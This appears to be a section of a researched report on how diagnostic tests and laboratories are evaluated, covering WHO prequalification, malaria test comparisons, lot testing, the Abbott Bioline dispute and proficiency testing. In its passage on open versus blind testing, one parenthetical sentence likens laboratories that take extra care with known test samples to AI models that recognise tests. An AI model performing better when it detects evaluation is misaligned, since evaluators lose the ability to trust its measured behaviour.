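WHO describes listed tests as acceptable "in principle" for UN agencies to buy. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also uses the list in its own purchasing rules. According to the Global Fund's *List of Rapid Diagnostic Test (RDT) Kits for Malaria* (2025), rapid malaria tests bought with the Fund's grants must have qualified through WHO prequalification, authorisation by certain strict regulators, or review by the Fund's own expert panel. Permission based on the panel's review can be temporary. For two tests from the South Korean company RapiGEN, it was due to expire on 14 January 2026.

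Manufacturers can therefore enter this market without prequalification, but prequalification gives a test access to several markets at once. WHO says its listings of all kinds of health products support billions of dollars of donor-funded purchases a year, nearly half of them vaccines. Many governments also consult the list when they buy products with their own money.

The list also helps with national licensing. Under WHO's collaborative registration procedure, a manufacturer can let WHO share its reports on the dossier, the inspection and the performance evaluation with a national regulator. The regulator must keep the reports confidential and make sure that the product submitted to it is the same one WHO assessed. It still makes its own decision but doesn't have to repeat WHO's work. WHO's *Prequalification of In Vitro Diagnostics* (2024) sets a target of 90 days for that decision, the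 same target as in Braniff's *Prequalification of IVDs and the Collaborative Registration Procedure* (2021).

This use of another authority's assessment is called **reliance**, and WHO practises it too. If a recognised regulator has already examined a test strictly, WHO does an abridged assessment based on a shorter dossier. The recognised regulators are those of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the bodies that assess devices for the European Union. A small country may therefore rely on a WHO assessment that relies partly on one by, say, the FDA. This saves a great deal of work, but an error in the first assessment can pass into every later one. National regulators may soon have more authorities to choose from. On 14 July 2026 WHO published a first interim list of regulators for medical devices, meant to support reliance, according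 to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026).

### Size, cost and time

By the end of 2025 WHO had listed more than 1,700 health products, but diagnostics make up a small part of the total. Braniff counted 103 prequalified diagnostics in March 2021 and 102 that December.

The current fees, which WHO (2025) says cover only part of its costs, are:

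| Fee | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Full assessment | 17,000 |
| Abridged assessment | 8,000 |
| Assessment of a change | 3,000 |
| Each year on the list, after the first 12 months | 4,000 |

A full assessment followed by five annual fees costs a company $37,000. The performance evaluation costs extra, and its price depends on the length and complexity of the work. If WHO commissions the evaluation instead of the company doing so, WHO adds 13 per cent for coordination, according to its schedule of evaluation fees (WHO, 2025).

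WHO's *Timelines* sets targets of 270 days for a full assessment and 100 days for an abridged one, for applications received since January 2026. These targets count only the time WHO takes, not the company's. For a full assessment, the 270 days are made up of 90 for the first review of the dossier, 60 for each of two rounds of corrections and 60 for the final amendments. The company has 30 days to respond in each round, plus an agreed period for the amendments, and it can ask for extensions of up to six months. The targets also exclude the performance evaluation and the initial check that the dossier is complete. A test that needs many corrections could therefore take well over a year even if WHO met every deadline.

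### Criticisms and the 2026 reform

WHO prequalification has long been criticised as slow. The Global Health Technologies Coalition and researchers at Duke University examined the timelines of more than two dozen prequalified products of various kinds and interviewed more than 20 experts for *Navigating complexity to improve global access*. As Health Policy Watch reported in 2022, they found that product developers were unsure how long reviews would take, faced heavy demands for data and had trouble seeing how prequalification fitted with WHO's other processes. According to the Coalition's *WHO prequalification process scorecard*, WHO also missed some of its own targets for diagnostics in 2023, probably because of the demands of the pandemic.

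The reform should make the timing more predictable. A slow performance evaluation is no longer part of the assessment, and WHO has dropped the evaluation entirely for many products, including tests that measure the amount of HIV in the blood, tests for SARS-CoV-2 and blood glucose meters. WHO has also planned more frequent sessions for reviewing dossiers in 2026.

This faster process involves less independent testing. For the exempt products, WHO expects manufacturers to include independent data in their dossiers, which is a weaker check than a new study commissioned under WHO's own protocol. Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, are a partial exception, because WHO accepts independent evaluations that apply an established set of criteria.

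Cost has probably become a bigger problem for some companies. Until the end of 2025, manufacturers could choose to have WHO pay the laboratory. Now they always pay it themselves, and the assessment fees have stayed the same. The extra cost will hardly matter to a large company, but it might matter to a small one with a test for a poor market.

Critics also object that the list covers few diseases. This is partly deliberate, since WHO accepts only tests that suit places with few resources, that a member state has requested and that its own guidelines recommend. The list doesn't help a country looking for a test outside these priorities, and WHO warns against judging a product's quality by its absence. The range is growing. In October 2025, WHO (2025) announced that it had listed a test for drug-resistant tuberculosis and two for HPV. *A significant milestone in the fight against malaria* (WHO,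 2026) describes three malaria tests listed in April 2026 for countries where some parasites have lost the genes for the proteins that many rapid tests detect.

A manufacturer with American or European approval may reasonably ask why its test needs another assessment by WHO. WHO replies that such approval gives some assurance about a test in the countries that granted it, but not always in places with fewer resources. This is a fair point about heat, untrained users and unreliable electricity, but it is less persuasive about basic chemistry, which is the same everywhere. The reform partly addresses this by recognising a wider range of foreign approvals and asking companies that have them for less evidence of analytical performance. WHO still inspects the site, reviews the labelling and requires a performance evaluation for the types of test that need one.

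### Does listing improve the tests that patients get?

WHO credits prequalification with increasing competition, lowering prices and raising manufacturing standards. It reports that manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries now make more than 40 per cent of listed medicines and 50 per cent of listed vaccines. These figures show that companies in these countries can meet the requirements, but they do not cover diagnostics or measure how many patients receive a correct result.

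A direct study would measure how accurate tests are in ordinary clinics before and after a country switches to listed products. Comparing listed with unlisted tests would be easier but less convincing, because companies with good products are more likely to apply, so their tests might have been better anyway. WHO has published comparisons of named malaria tests, but there is little evidence of either kind for other diseases.

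There is good reason to expect some benefit, because companies have to correct critical faults before listing, and a test that fails in the laboratory cannot return without a new design. But outsiders can't measure how large the benefit is, because WHO need not publish the results of the tests that failed. With those results, researchers could count the poor products the scheme had kept off the list and see how poor they were. The draft included a promise to publish failed results, and the decision to drop that promise has also made it harder for WHO to demonstrate the value of its work.

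The Meril case supports both sides. The inspection revealed problems that a laboratory evaluation of two lots could easily have missed, and WHO acted on them. But the products had been on the list until then, so buyers had reason to trust them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many patients received wrong results.

Nor can listing protect kits from poor storage, handling or transport, which WHO warns buyers can affect their quality.

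## Did published comparisons improve the malaria tests that countries bought?

WHO now promises to publish results only for tests that pass its evaluation. But in eight rounds between 2008 and 2018, it compared rapid malaria tests in the laboratory and published their scores by product name, including the bad scores.

A rapid malaria test is a strip that takes a drop of blood and shows a coloured line within half an hour if the blood contains certain proteins from the parasite. Most tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2. Tests for *Plasmodium vivax*, another common species, usually detect an enzyme called pLDH. Before these tests, health workers diagnosed most patients from symptoms alone, although many other infections cause the same fever as malaria.

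The first rapid malaria tests went on sale in the early 1990s, mostly in countries that hardly regulated them, and within about ten years reports emerged that some worked badly in the field. *A review of the WHO malaria rapid diagnostic test product testing programme* (Cunningham, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes how WHO responded. WHO's main partners were the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit in Geneva, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which did the laboratory work.

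### Building the panel and refilling it

The programme collected blood from malaria patients in 12 countries in Africa, Asia and South America. Laboratories identified the parasite species in each sample. They also measured the parasite proteins that the tests detect, because samples with equal numbers of parasites can contain different amounts of these proteins. They kept only samples with a single species and with protein levels high enough to match real illness.

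The main panel had about 100 samples of *P. falciparum* and 35 of *P. vivax*. The laboratory diluted each to two strengths, 200 parasites per microlitre of blood and 2,000 (5,000 in some early rounds). WHO expects a test to detect malaria at the weaker strength. The panel also had 100 samples without malaria, half from healthy people and half containing other infections or immune factors that might cause a false positive.

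Each company sent more than 1,000 kits from two lots of its own choosing. CDC first tested them on 20 laboratory-grown strains and dropped any product that did badly even at the higher strength. It also stored kits for two months at up to 45°C to see whether they still worked.

A round of testing used up some of the samples, so the programme replaced them and checked that protein levels in the refilled panel did not differ statistically from those in the previous panel. Without this check, a product's score could have risen because the panel had become easier. With only 35 *P. vivax* samples, however, the statistical comparison could easily have missed a modest change. Anyone who replaces items in an AI benchmark likewise has to match their difficulty.

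### The panel detection score

The programme's main measure was the **panel detection score**, the percentage of samples detected. At the lower strength, the laboratory ran four kits on each sample, two from each lot, and counted the sample as detected only if all four were positive.

This is a strict rule. If each kit has a 93 per cent chance of detecting a weak sample, and the kits fail independently, the chance that all four are positive is 0.93⁴, so the product scores about 75 per cent.

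In practice, failures may cluster in the most difficult samples. A product that always detected three quarters of the samples and never detected the rest would also score 75 per cent, with only 75 per cent of its kits positive. If each of the remaining samples instead had a single negative kit, the score would be the same, but 93.75 per cent of kits would be positive.

WHO's *Recommended selection criteria for procurement of malaria rapid diagnostic tests* (2018) warned buyers that the score isn't the test's sensitivity. A product that scores 75 per cent may detect nearly all patients where parasite levels are high. The limits from the FDA's COVID-19 panel aren't the tests' sensitivity either.

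In 2009 WHO recommended that countries buy only products that scored at least 50 per cent for the species they were meant to detect. It raised the minimum to 75 per cent in 2012. Products also had to give false positives on fewer than 10 per cent of samples without malaria and invalid results less than 5 per cent of the time.

One resubmitted product shows why the limit on false positives was necessary. Between rounds 4 and 5, the *P. falciparum* detection score of the One Step Malaria P.F/P.V cassette rose from 50 to 92 per cent and its *P. vivax* score rose from zero to 100 per cent. Judged on detection alone, it would have been one of the programme's great successes, but its false-positive rate on healthy blood rose from 1.3 to 77.1 per cent.

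### Results of the eight rounds

The programme carried out 332 evaluations of 227 different products. The table applies the stricter 2012 criteria to the first and last rounds.

| | Round 1 (2008) | Round 8 (2016–2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at least 75% for *P. falciparum* | 18 of 41 | 30 of 34 |
| Scored at least 75% for *P. vivax* | 6 of 25 | 22 of 24 |
| Met all the criteria | 11 of 41 (27%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |

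False positives became more common at first, then declined. In round 5, eight of 42 products gave false positives on more than 10 per cent of the healthy samples, compared with two of 34 in round 8.

Companies could resubmit a product whenever they liked, and they voluntarily resubmitted 53. The *P. falciparum* scores of these products rose by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the *P. vivax* scores, for the 37 products that had them, rose by 35.5 points. Fifteen of the 53 met all the criteria on their first attempt, and 31 did on their latest. The ParaHIT-f cassette's *P. falciparum* score rose from 39.2 to 84.9 per cent, and Paracheck Pf's rose from 54.4 to 95.9 per cent.

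From round 5, companies also had to resubmit each product within five years to keep it in the published results. They made only 19 of the 98 resubmissions that fell due. The *P. falciparum* scores of those 19 products fell by a median of 6.8 points, although 12 products met all the criteria both times. One CareStart test detected 91.4 per cent of the *P. vivax* samples in round 3 but none when it was due for retesting. The company voluntarily resubmitted it for round 8, where it scored 97.1 per cent.

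Chance probably explains part of both patterns. With 100 samples, a product whose true score is 75 per cent will often score four or five points higher or lower. A company with an unlucky result has a reason to try again and will usually do better, while a product that passed with a lucky result will tend to score lower at its compulsory retest. A slightly harder panel in later rounds could also have lowered the scores. But neither can explain a rise of 40 points.

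### Did publication cause the improvement?

WHO attributes a "dramatic" improvement in quality to the evaluations. The share of good products in each round is weak evidence for this, because the products differed between rounds. Companies did not resubmit 79 of the 98 products due for compulsory retesting. Some of these may have been poor and others merely discontinued, but either way they dropped out of the results. In five of the eight rounds, CDC also had more applications than it could handle and limited each company to a few products, so companies presumably sent their best.

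Sales figures are more useful, because they measure what buyers chose. In a FIND survey of manufacturers, the share of tests sold that scored at least 75 per cent rose from 23 per cent in 2007 to 57 per cent in 2009, 78 per cent in 2010 and 93 per cent in 2014. WHO published the first results in 2009, so some of the rise between 2007 and 2009 may have happened before then.

Publication also coincided with new purchasing rules. From 2009, the major public buyers required tests to be on WHO's recommended list, which depended on the scores. A company with a low score risked losing its largest customers even if no doctor read the report. The sales figures therefore cannot fully separate the effect of publishing the scores from the effect of the rules.

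In 2010 WHO still asked for a score of only 50 per cent, yet 78 per cent of the tests sold scored 75 or more. This is one sign that buyers used the ranking to choose tests well above the minimum. However, some buyers may have set stricter rules of their own, and WHO had advised aiming higher where malaria was rare.

The clearest link between testing and better use is a change to the kits' instructions. In round 1, staff read each kit at the earliest time the company recommended and again a little later, and the later reading was often more accurate. After the programme told the companies, many changed the waiting time from 15 to 20 minutes. The longer wait improved the results without any change to the kit, though it helps patients only if health workers follow the new instructions.

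The programme's effect on the quality of the kits themselves is harder to judge. Kits may also have improved because manufacturers were gaining experience and because demand surged after WHO advised in 2010 that every suspected case should be tested before treatment. The programme had no control group, such as rapid tests for another disease whose makers faced no published comparison. If those tests had improved as much, less of the improvement in malaria kits could be attributed to publication.

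Many of the review's authors worked for WHO, FIND, CDC or the laboratories that ran the programme, so they had an interest in a favourable verdict. But the review includes the scores of individual resubmitted products, including the declines and the cassette with 77 per cent false positives, so readers can check the averages. There is strong evidence that published scores and purchasing rules together moved countries towards better tests. The evidence that they led manufacturers to produce better tests is suggestive, and its best support is the largest voluntary improvements.

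### Checking lots after purchase

Two lots chosen by a company cannot show what its later lots will be like. From 2007, WHO and FIND therefore offered **lot testing**, in which a reference laboratory in the Philippines or Cambodia checked kits from a production lot before they went to clinics. The kits had to detect every weak sample every time. The laboratories also stored some kits and tested them again later.

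*Keep the quality high* (Incardona, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the laboratories checked 6,056 lots by the end of 2017, representing about 1.6 billion tests. Sixty-nine lots failed, 26 on arrival and 43 after long storage. The 26 that failed on arrival contained more than seven million tests that could have reached patients. In 24 of the 43 that failed after storage, liquid had partly evaporated from small single-use vials. These 24 lots came from three companies with prequalified products, and WHO advised buyers to avoid the five affected products until the companies fixed the problem.

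The low failure rate does not prove the checks were unnecessary, because the prospect of testing may have made companies more careful. In a 2014 survey, 11 of 35 manufacturers said that lot testing had led them to improve their own checks or the samples used in them.

Each lot cost about $255 to test. Since an average lot contained 283,000 tests, this was less than a tenth of a cent per test. The whole service cost about $178,500 a year, in a market worth around $120 million.

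Even so, it lost its main funding in 2017, when a grant from UNITAID, an international fund for health products, ended. WHO found money for the Philippine laboratory but stopped replacing samples as they ran out. Also in 2017, the Global Fund, which had required lot testing for tests bought with its grants, began asking countries to arrange their own monitoring instead. India and Nigeria set up laboratories for this. Incardona and colleagues, several of whom worked for FIND or WHO, argued that most countries could not do this soon, because they would have to prepare samples with known protein levels and would use them only occasionally. By 2023 the Philippine laboratory was the only one that WHO still sponsored (WHO, 2023).

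Lot testing can also miss problems in a factory. WHO (2026) reported that the Philippine laboratory had checked 29 lots of Meril's malaria tests in about a year and found no failures before WHO delisted the company's products. The lots may have been sound, or the factory faults that WHO's inspectors found may have involved risks that testing with a few blood samples could not reveal. The Global Fund (2025) took all Meril's products off its own list three days after WHO's notice of concern, before WHO delisted them.

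### Parasites without HRP2

Some *P. falciparum* parasites have lost the gene for HRP2, so a test that detects only this protein cannot find them, however well made it is. WHO's *Malaria rapid diagnostic test performance* records that the programme first included a panel of these parasites in round 8, the last round. In earlier rounds, the programme selected samples with enough HRP2 to detect, so a high score did not show that a test could find parasites that produced none.

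Lot testing helped reveal the problem in Eritrea. Laboratories found no defect in kits that had given false negatives there, so researchers examined the parasites and found that many had lost the gene.

WHO (2026) reported that HRP2 tests missed up to 80 per cent of cases in some countries in the Horn of Africa. WHO now recommends switching to tests for another protein when missing genes cause HRP2 tests to miss more than 5 per cent of cases. The three tests it listed in April 2026 detect a form of pLDH that the parasite cannot easily lose.

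### The dispute over Abbott's test

In 2022 and 2023, health workers in a remote part of western Myanmar reported that Abbott's Bioline Malaria Ag P.f/P.v, the most common malaria test in Myanmar and several neighbouring countries, no longer worked as well. Five young children reportedly died of *P. falciparum* malaria after repeated negative results. *The underperforming Abbott-Bioline Malaria Ag P.f/P.v rapid diagnostic test* (Thein, Soe and colleagues, 2025) compared the test with microscopy during an outbreak in December 2024. The test detected 11 of 46 *P. vivax* infections in people with fever, or 24 per cent. Among the 28 people with at least 200 parasites per microlitre, it still missed 17.

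The study used only one lot, but researchers on the Thai border had already found similar problems with several other lots. *Investigating the Abbott-Bioline™ malaria antigen Pf/Pv rapid diagnostic test*, by Aung, Thu and colleagues, reported a sensitivity of 18 per cent for *P. falciparum* and 44 per cent for *P. vivax*.

Abbott said that its review and further tests by a WHO-qualified laboratory showed the product "performing as intended", according to SciDev.Net's *Malaria rapid diagnostic test ‘not fit for purpose’* (2025). The company stressed that users must treat any line as positive, however faint. Thein and colleagues had already checked for missed faint lines by analysing photographs of the kits with image software, which also found no line on the false negatives.

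The strongest evidence in the test's favour comes from Madagascar. In *Field and laboratory evaluation of Abbott-Bioline™ Malaria Ag Pf/Pv RDT performance*, Fenomanana, Ravoavy and colleagues (2026) used four of the lots from the Thai border study and measured a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent against microscopy. They attributed the difference from the border study's results mainly to their patients, who averaged about 10,000 parasites per microlitre. Many people in the border study had no symptoms and far fewer parasites.

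This can explain only part of the difference. At the border, the test also missed 11 of 20 *P. falciparum* infections in people with fever, who had 512 to 42,320 parasites per microlitre. When Fenomanana and colleagues tried the same lots on a laboratory strain, every kit showed at least a very faint line at 1,621 parasites per microlitre and a clear one at 5,708. The border researchers also ruled out poor storage. The Madagascar study included only three *P. vivax* infections, too few to test the complaint from Myanmar.

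Failure rates also differed between lots, and lot testing exists to find such differences. At 373 parasites per microlitre, one kit in five failed in three of the lots, but four in five failed in the fourth.

WHO received the border findings in August 2024. In March 2025 it published a notice about "all malaria rapid diagnostic tests" that described faint lines but did not name a manufacturer (WHO, 2025). A spokesperson told Medical Device Network that WHO could not give more detail about the products. In an internal memo in April, WHO named Abbott and said that user error did not seem to be the cause. Thein and colleagues objected that the public notice cast doubt on every brand, while clinics kept using the one with the most complaints. WHO replied that complaints about other brands were also rising and that it had inspected Abbott's factory and found no reason to remove the test.

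An earlier version, sold as SD Bioline Malaria Ag P.f/P.v, had scored 92 per cent for *P. falciparum* and 94.3 per cent for *P. vivax* in round 6, in 2014 and 2015. Under the five-year retesting rule, it would have been due again by about 2020, before the complaints began. Keeping to that schedule might therefore not have caught the problem in time. But after the complaints began, a new round could have compared Abbott's current kits with other brands on the same samples. Instead, the argument has depended largely on studies of different patients in different countries.

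## How do comparison schemes find laboratories that get results wrong?

The dispute over Abbott's malaria test was partly about whether health workers had overlooked faint lines. The usual check on how well people use a test is proficiency testing, in which many laboratories analyse the same samples.

The American system goes back to 1946, when volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware analysed the same 12 samples. So many results were unsatisfactory that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) started a voluntary programme (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008, *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*). The federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) extended compulsory proficiency testing to every laboratory that does more than the simplest tests.

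### A round, step by step

Two documents guide organisers in many countries. ISO/IEC 17043 sets out what makes an organiser competent and impartial. ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) gives the statistical methods for designing a round and analysing the results.

To check how well laboratories measure the amount of a virus in blood, an organiser makes one large batch of material, mixes it thoroughly and divides it into vials. The vials have to be nearly identical, or a laboratory could get a bad score because of its vial. The organiser picks perhaps ten vials at random and measures each one twice. Two readings of the same vial differ only through measurement error, so any extra variation between vials comes from real differences in their contents. A common rule is that the standard deviation of these real differences must be at most 0.3 times the standard deviation that the scheme allows laboratories.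 Since variances add, differences of that size would increase the scatter of the results by only about 4 per cent (√(1 + 0.3²) = 1.04).

The organiser also checks that the material is stable by measuring vials again after storage and after exposure to simulated shipping conditions. It then sends out the samples with instructions and a deadline. American schemes typically run three rounds a year with five samples each.

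Next, the organiser needs an **assigned value**, its best estimate of the right answer. The organiser may know how much virus it put in the samples, or it may measure them with a reference method. Otherwise it can use the results of a few expert laboratories or the average of all participants' results. A "robust" average gives little weight to extreme results, so one laboratory that reports in the wrong unit hardly affects it.

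### Scoring a result

The usual score is the **z-score**:

*z* = (result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

Laboratories often report amounts of virus as logarithms to base 10. If the assigned value is 4.00 log units, the allowed standard deviation is 0.25 and a laboratory reports 4.60, then *z* = 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4. The laboratory has reported about four times the assigned amount of virus. The table shows the usual limits for this sample.

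| *z*, ignoring its sign | Reported log value | Amount of virus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 3.50 to 4.50 | About 3,200 to 32,000 | Acceptable |
| Between 2 and 3 | 3.25 to 3.50, or 4.50 to 4.75 | About 1,800 to 3,200, or 32,000 to 56,000 | Warning |
| 3 or more | 3.25 or less, or 4.75 or more | Below about 1,800, or above 56,000 | Action needed |

If results follow a bell curve with the allowed standard deviation, a sound laboratory will score above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty, and above 3 or below −3 about three times in a thousand. A single warning is therefore only a reason to look for a problem. Two in a row would happen by chance about one time in 500.

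The score depends heavily on the allowed deviation. If it were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the same result would score 1.7 and pass. Some organisers calculate the allowed deviation from the spread of the participants' results, which makes the test more lenient when the laboratories are worse. The introduction to ISO 13528, which Metrologus (2025) reproduces, favours setting the allowed deviation consistently, based on what the results will be used for.

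Other schemes set fixed limits. In a 2012 round for arsenic in blood, the Wadsworth Center (2012), New York State's public health laboratory, accepted results within 6 micrograms per litre or 20 per cent of the target, whichever was greater. The lowest target was 6.9 micrograms per litre, so any result from 0.9 to 12.9 passed for that sample. Even so, two of the 20 laboratories had at least two of their five results outside the limits.

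A z-score ignores how certain a laboratory is of its result. When laboratories state their uncertainty, the organiser can use the **normalised error**, *E*<sub>n</sub>:

*E*<sub>n</sub> = (result − reference value) / √(*U*<sub>lab</sub>² + *U*<sub>ref</sub>²)

Each *U* is an expanded uncertainty, a margin set so that the range from *U* below a value to *U* above it should contain the truth about 95 per cent of the time. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. If the laboratory above reported 4.60 ± 0.50 and the reference value was 4.00 ± 0.10, *E*<sub>n</sub> would be 0.60 / 0.51, or about 1.2. The laboratory would fail because its stated uncertainty was too small for the size of its error. With a stated uncertainty of 0.70 it would score 0.85 and pass, although its result would be no closer to the reference value. An organiser that uses *E*<sub>n</sub> therefore also has to check whether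 the stated uncertainty is small enough for the result to be useful.

### Feedback and sanctions

Each laboratory receives a report comparing its results with the targets and with other laboratories' results. The report is most useful if it arrives quickly, while staff can still trace what went wrong. Peterson and colleagues heard of laboratories that had to analyse the next round's samples before receiving their results from the last one.

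Some schemes retest laboratories that fail so they can show they have fixed the problem. The Polish scheme described in *Control of Residues of Antimicrobial Substances by Screening Methods in Raw Milk* holds one main round a year, with 157 to 168 participants, and extra rounds for official and registered laboratories with unsatisfactory results.

In the United States, a laboratory normally passes if at least four of its five results are within the limits, though compatibility testing for blood transfusion requires all five. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as repeated failure, according to the Wadsworth Center. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that enforces CLIA, can then impose sanctions. Inspectors often begin with a laboratory's scores from the past year or two and expect it to have investigated any failures.

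Five samples give only a rough idea of a laboratory's quality. If one in five of a laboratory's results is outside the limits and its errors are independent, it would still pass a given round about 74 per cent of the time. It would fail at least two of the year's three rounds only about one time in six. The scheme is much better at catching a constant fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument, because that can affect all five samples.

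### Errors that participants share

The average of the participants' results is a good target only if their errors roughly cancel out. Many schemes make a good target harder to obtain by using processed samples, such as freeze-dried serum. These samples may lack commutability, which means that two brands of test can give different results on them even if they give the same results on patients' blood. Organisers avoid penalising laboratories for this by comparing each one only with its **peer group**, the laboratories that use the same method. But if every laboratory using a certain brand gets results that are 30 per cent too high, the group's average is also 30 per cent too high, and they all get good scores.

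In *Accuracy-based proficiency testing for estradiol measurements*, Cao, Rej and colleagues measured how much pass rates depend on the values that laboratories' results are compared with. They sent serum from five single donors to 76 laboratories certified by New York State. CDC used a reference method to measure the true level of estradiol, a sex hormone, in each sample. Between 59 and 87 per cent of the laboratories would have passed when compared with CDC's values, depending on which of three sets of limits applied. More than 95 per cent would have passed under any of these limits if their results had been compared with peer-group averages instead.

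The errors were worst at low concentrations. Laboratories reported values from 19 to 138 picograms per millilitre for a sample that contained 28.4. None of the nine common testing systems came within CDC's limit of 12.5 per cent for either of the two samples with the lowest concentrations. Doctors need accurate low readings for patients such as women taking breast cancer drugs that suppress the hormone.

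An earlier study used more single-donor samples to separate the errors of brands from those of laboratories. For *Measurements for 8 Common Analytes in Native Sera Identify Inadequate Standardization*, Stepman, Tiikkainen and colleagues sent 20 frozen serum samples to 63 laboratories that used equipment from six manufacturers. Each laboratory measured eight common substances, including glucose and cholesterol. The targets for total cholesterol, creatinine and uric acid came from reference methods, and the other targets were averages across the brands, with outliers removed.

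Laboratories with the same equipment mostly agreed well, typically with a standard deviation of about 2 per cent at middle and high concentrations. The table shows the four brands that Stepman and colleagues singled out for large errors. The last column gives the gap between the two most extreme laboratories of any brand, in percentage points.

| Substance | Manufacturer | Average error of its test | Gap between laboratories |
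|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Siemens | −4.2% | 26 |
| Phosphate | Ortho | +8.9% | 19 |
| Triglycerides | Beckman Coulter | +5.4% | 28 |
| Uric acid | Thermo Scientific | +6.4% | 18 |

An Ortho laboratory whose phosphate results were 9 per cent too high would have looked normal beside other Ortho laboratories. The last column also shows that brands were only part of the problem. At low concentrations, the gap reached 64 points for both triglycerides and LDL cholesterol.

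Having 20 samples helped the team work out what kind of error a test was making. If a test reads every sample too high by a similar percentage, the likely cause is its calibration. If the error changes from one person's blood to another's, something else in the blood may be interfering. The results for HDL and LDL cholesterol suggested interference. A pooled sample can hide this interference, because mixing many people's blood dilutes whatever is unusual in one person's.

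The study also checked whether a scheme needs reference methods. For the three substances that had one, the average across brands was within 1.9 per cent of the reference value, so Stepman and colleagues considered the average a reasonable and cheaper substitute. It would not have worked for estradiol, where results for the two weakest samples were 34 and 40 per cent too high on average because nearly all the common systems had errors in the same direction. An organiser cannot tell whether the average is accurate without measuring at least some samples by a reference method.

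Jones's *The role of EQA in harmonization in laboratory medicine* describes a six-category ranking of comparison schemes. The top category requires samples with verified commutability, target values from a reference method or certified material, and repeated samples to show how consistent each laboratory is. Weykamp, Secchiero and colleagues ran a scheme with such samples and targets across Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom.

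Most schemes have to compromise on their samples. A large scheme needs enough material for hundreds of laboratories, including some with values in the range found in disease, which healthy donors cannot supply. Stepman and colleagues had at most 180 millilitres of each serum, and their donors' values were mostly normal. They also assumed, without testing, that their samples were commutable. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data through the sporadic inclusion* describes a cheaper option, which is to add a few unprocessed samples to an ordinary scheme from time to time.

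### When laboratories know it is a test

Most proficiency testing is **open**, meaning that laboratories know which samples are tests. In **blind** testing, the organiser disguises the samples as patients' samples. The difference matters because staff can take special care with a test. Before CLIA, some American laboratories gave the samples to their best technician, or measured them several times and reported the average. Averaging four readings halves the random error, but a patient's sample usually gets only one. Some laboratories also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first, according to anecdotal evidence in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*. (AI evaluators face a similar problem if a model can recognise a test.)

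CDC looked for this effect in surveys around 1980 by sending laboratories carefully checked samples by the same route as patients' samples. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* that good results on openly mailed samples did not necessarily mean that a laboratory's routine work was good.

In the best-known case, Hansen, Caudill and Boone of CDC reported in *JAMA* in 1985 on 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. CDC had submitted prepared samples through the clinics, and some laboratories missed certain drugs in most or all of the samples that contained them. In an open CAP survey of 465 drug-testing laboratories a year later, 94.9 per cent of results were accurate (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The two studies used different laboratories and samples, so the gap between their results does not measure how much extra care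 laboratories take when they know they are being tested.

Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent both open and blind urine samples to each of 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. The laboratories were less accurate on the blind samples, where they failed to detect some of the drugs.

The most detailed comparison of open and blind testing is for lead in blood. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent portions of the same blood to up to 42 laboratories, both openly as test samples and blind, disguised as patients' specimens. They judged 4.5 per cent of the open results unacceptable, compared with 17.7 per cent of the blind ones. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on the two kinds of sample. Seven of the 22 passed on their open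 results but would have failed on their blind ones.

Parsons and colleagues concluded that most of the differences were clinically insignificant. That may be right for individual patients, because a result can fall just outside the limits without changing treatment. But nearly a third of the 22 laboratories passed the open test and would have failed the blind one, a serious weakness in a scheme meant to identify poor laboratories.

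Special care may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample also goes through the laboratory's ordinary reception, labelling and reporting, where other mistakes can happen. Blind testing is still the more realistic check, because it makes no difference to a patient where the mistake occurred.

The main obstacle to blind testing is that the organiser has to invent a patient, find a clinic willing to send the sample, and make the container and paperwork look ordinary. This is easier for an organisation that controls how samples arrive. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its own staff with disguised evidence in toxicology, firearms, fingerprints and other sections, in addition to the open tests that its accreditation requires. Parsons and colleagues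 suggested that even occasional blind samples might discourage laboratories from treating open ones specially.

### The American ban on sharing test samples

Some laboratories used to compare their answers with each other before submitting them. CLIA's rules prohibit this and require laboratories to test the organiser's samples the same way they test patients' samples.

The one important exception to equal treatment is that a laboratory must not send a proficiency testing sample elsewhere to confirm a result, even if it routinely does this with some patients' samples. The score would then partly measure the other laboratory's work. Laboratories also must not discuss their results with each other before the deadline.

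Under the original law, a laboratory that intentionally sent a test sample to another laboratory for analysis lost its certificate for at least a year. Its owner could also be barred from running any laboratory for two years, which could affect a whole hospital group. In 2012 Congress made revocation optional so that CMS could give lighter penalties for less serious cases.

The ban addresses collusion, which can leave evidence such as shipping records. It is much harder to prove that a technician was unusually careful.

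### Do better scores mean better routine work?

CLIA assumes that a laboratory's scores in a comparison scheme predict the quality of its routine work. Peterson and colleagues called this assumption largely untested and found no study that clearly showed that taking part in a scheme reduces errors on patients' samples. The working group behind their review included people from CAP and other organisations that run schemes, who had little reason to understate the benefits.

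Scores might be a poor guide even if laboratories give the test samples no special care. Proficiency testing mostly checks the analysis, so it misses errors such as taking blood from the wrong patient. The samples may also be too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a proficiency test has to include a range of difficulties to distinguish the best performers from the worst. Organisers of medical schemes tend to avoid values near the limits of what instruments can measure, because laboratories often disagree there. For estradiol, however, accuracy was worst at low values, where errors could harm patients.

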